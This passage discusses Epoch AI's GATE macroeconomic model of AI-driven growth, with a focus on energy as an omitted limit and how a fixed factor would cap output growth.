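If AI also sped up general research, growth in the model would accelerate without limit for many parameter settings, and the planner's best consumption path would become very hard to compute. A usable version would probably need planetary limits on energy, heat and raw materials, so Epoch AI left general technical progress for future work.

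However, those limits could matter even without it. In GATE's default scenario, the economy grows 23% in 2027 from added labour and machinery alone. At that rate, energy use would double in a little over three years if energy use per dollar of output stayed the same. Potlogea and Ho's list of things critics say GATE lacks includes robotics, market power and slow adoption of new technology, but not energy.

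Epoch AI plans to allow stronger complementarity between labour, capital and fixed factors in later releases of GATE. If the fixed factor F stood for energy, this change would make energy limit output in the model. F would also have to grow as the planner invested in power stations. If F stayed constant, with a 5% cost share and an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, GATE's economy could never become more than 6% larger than it was in 2025.
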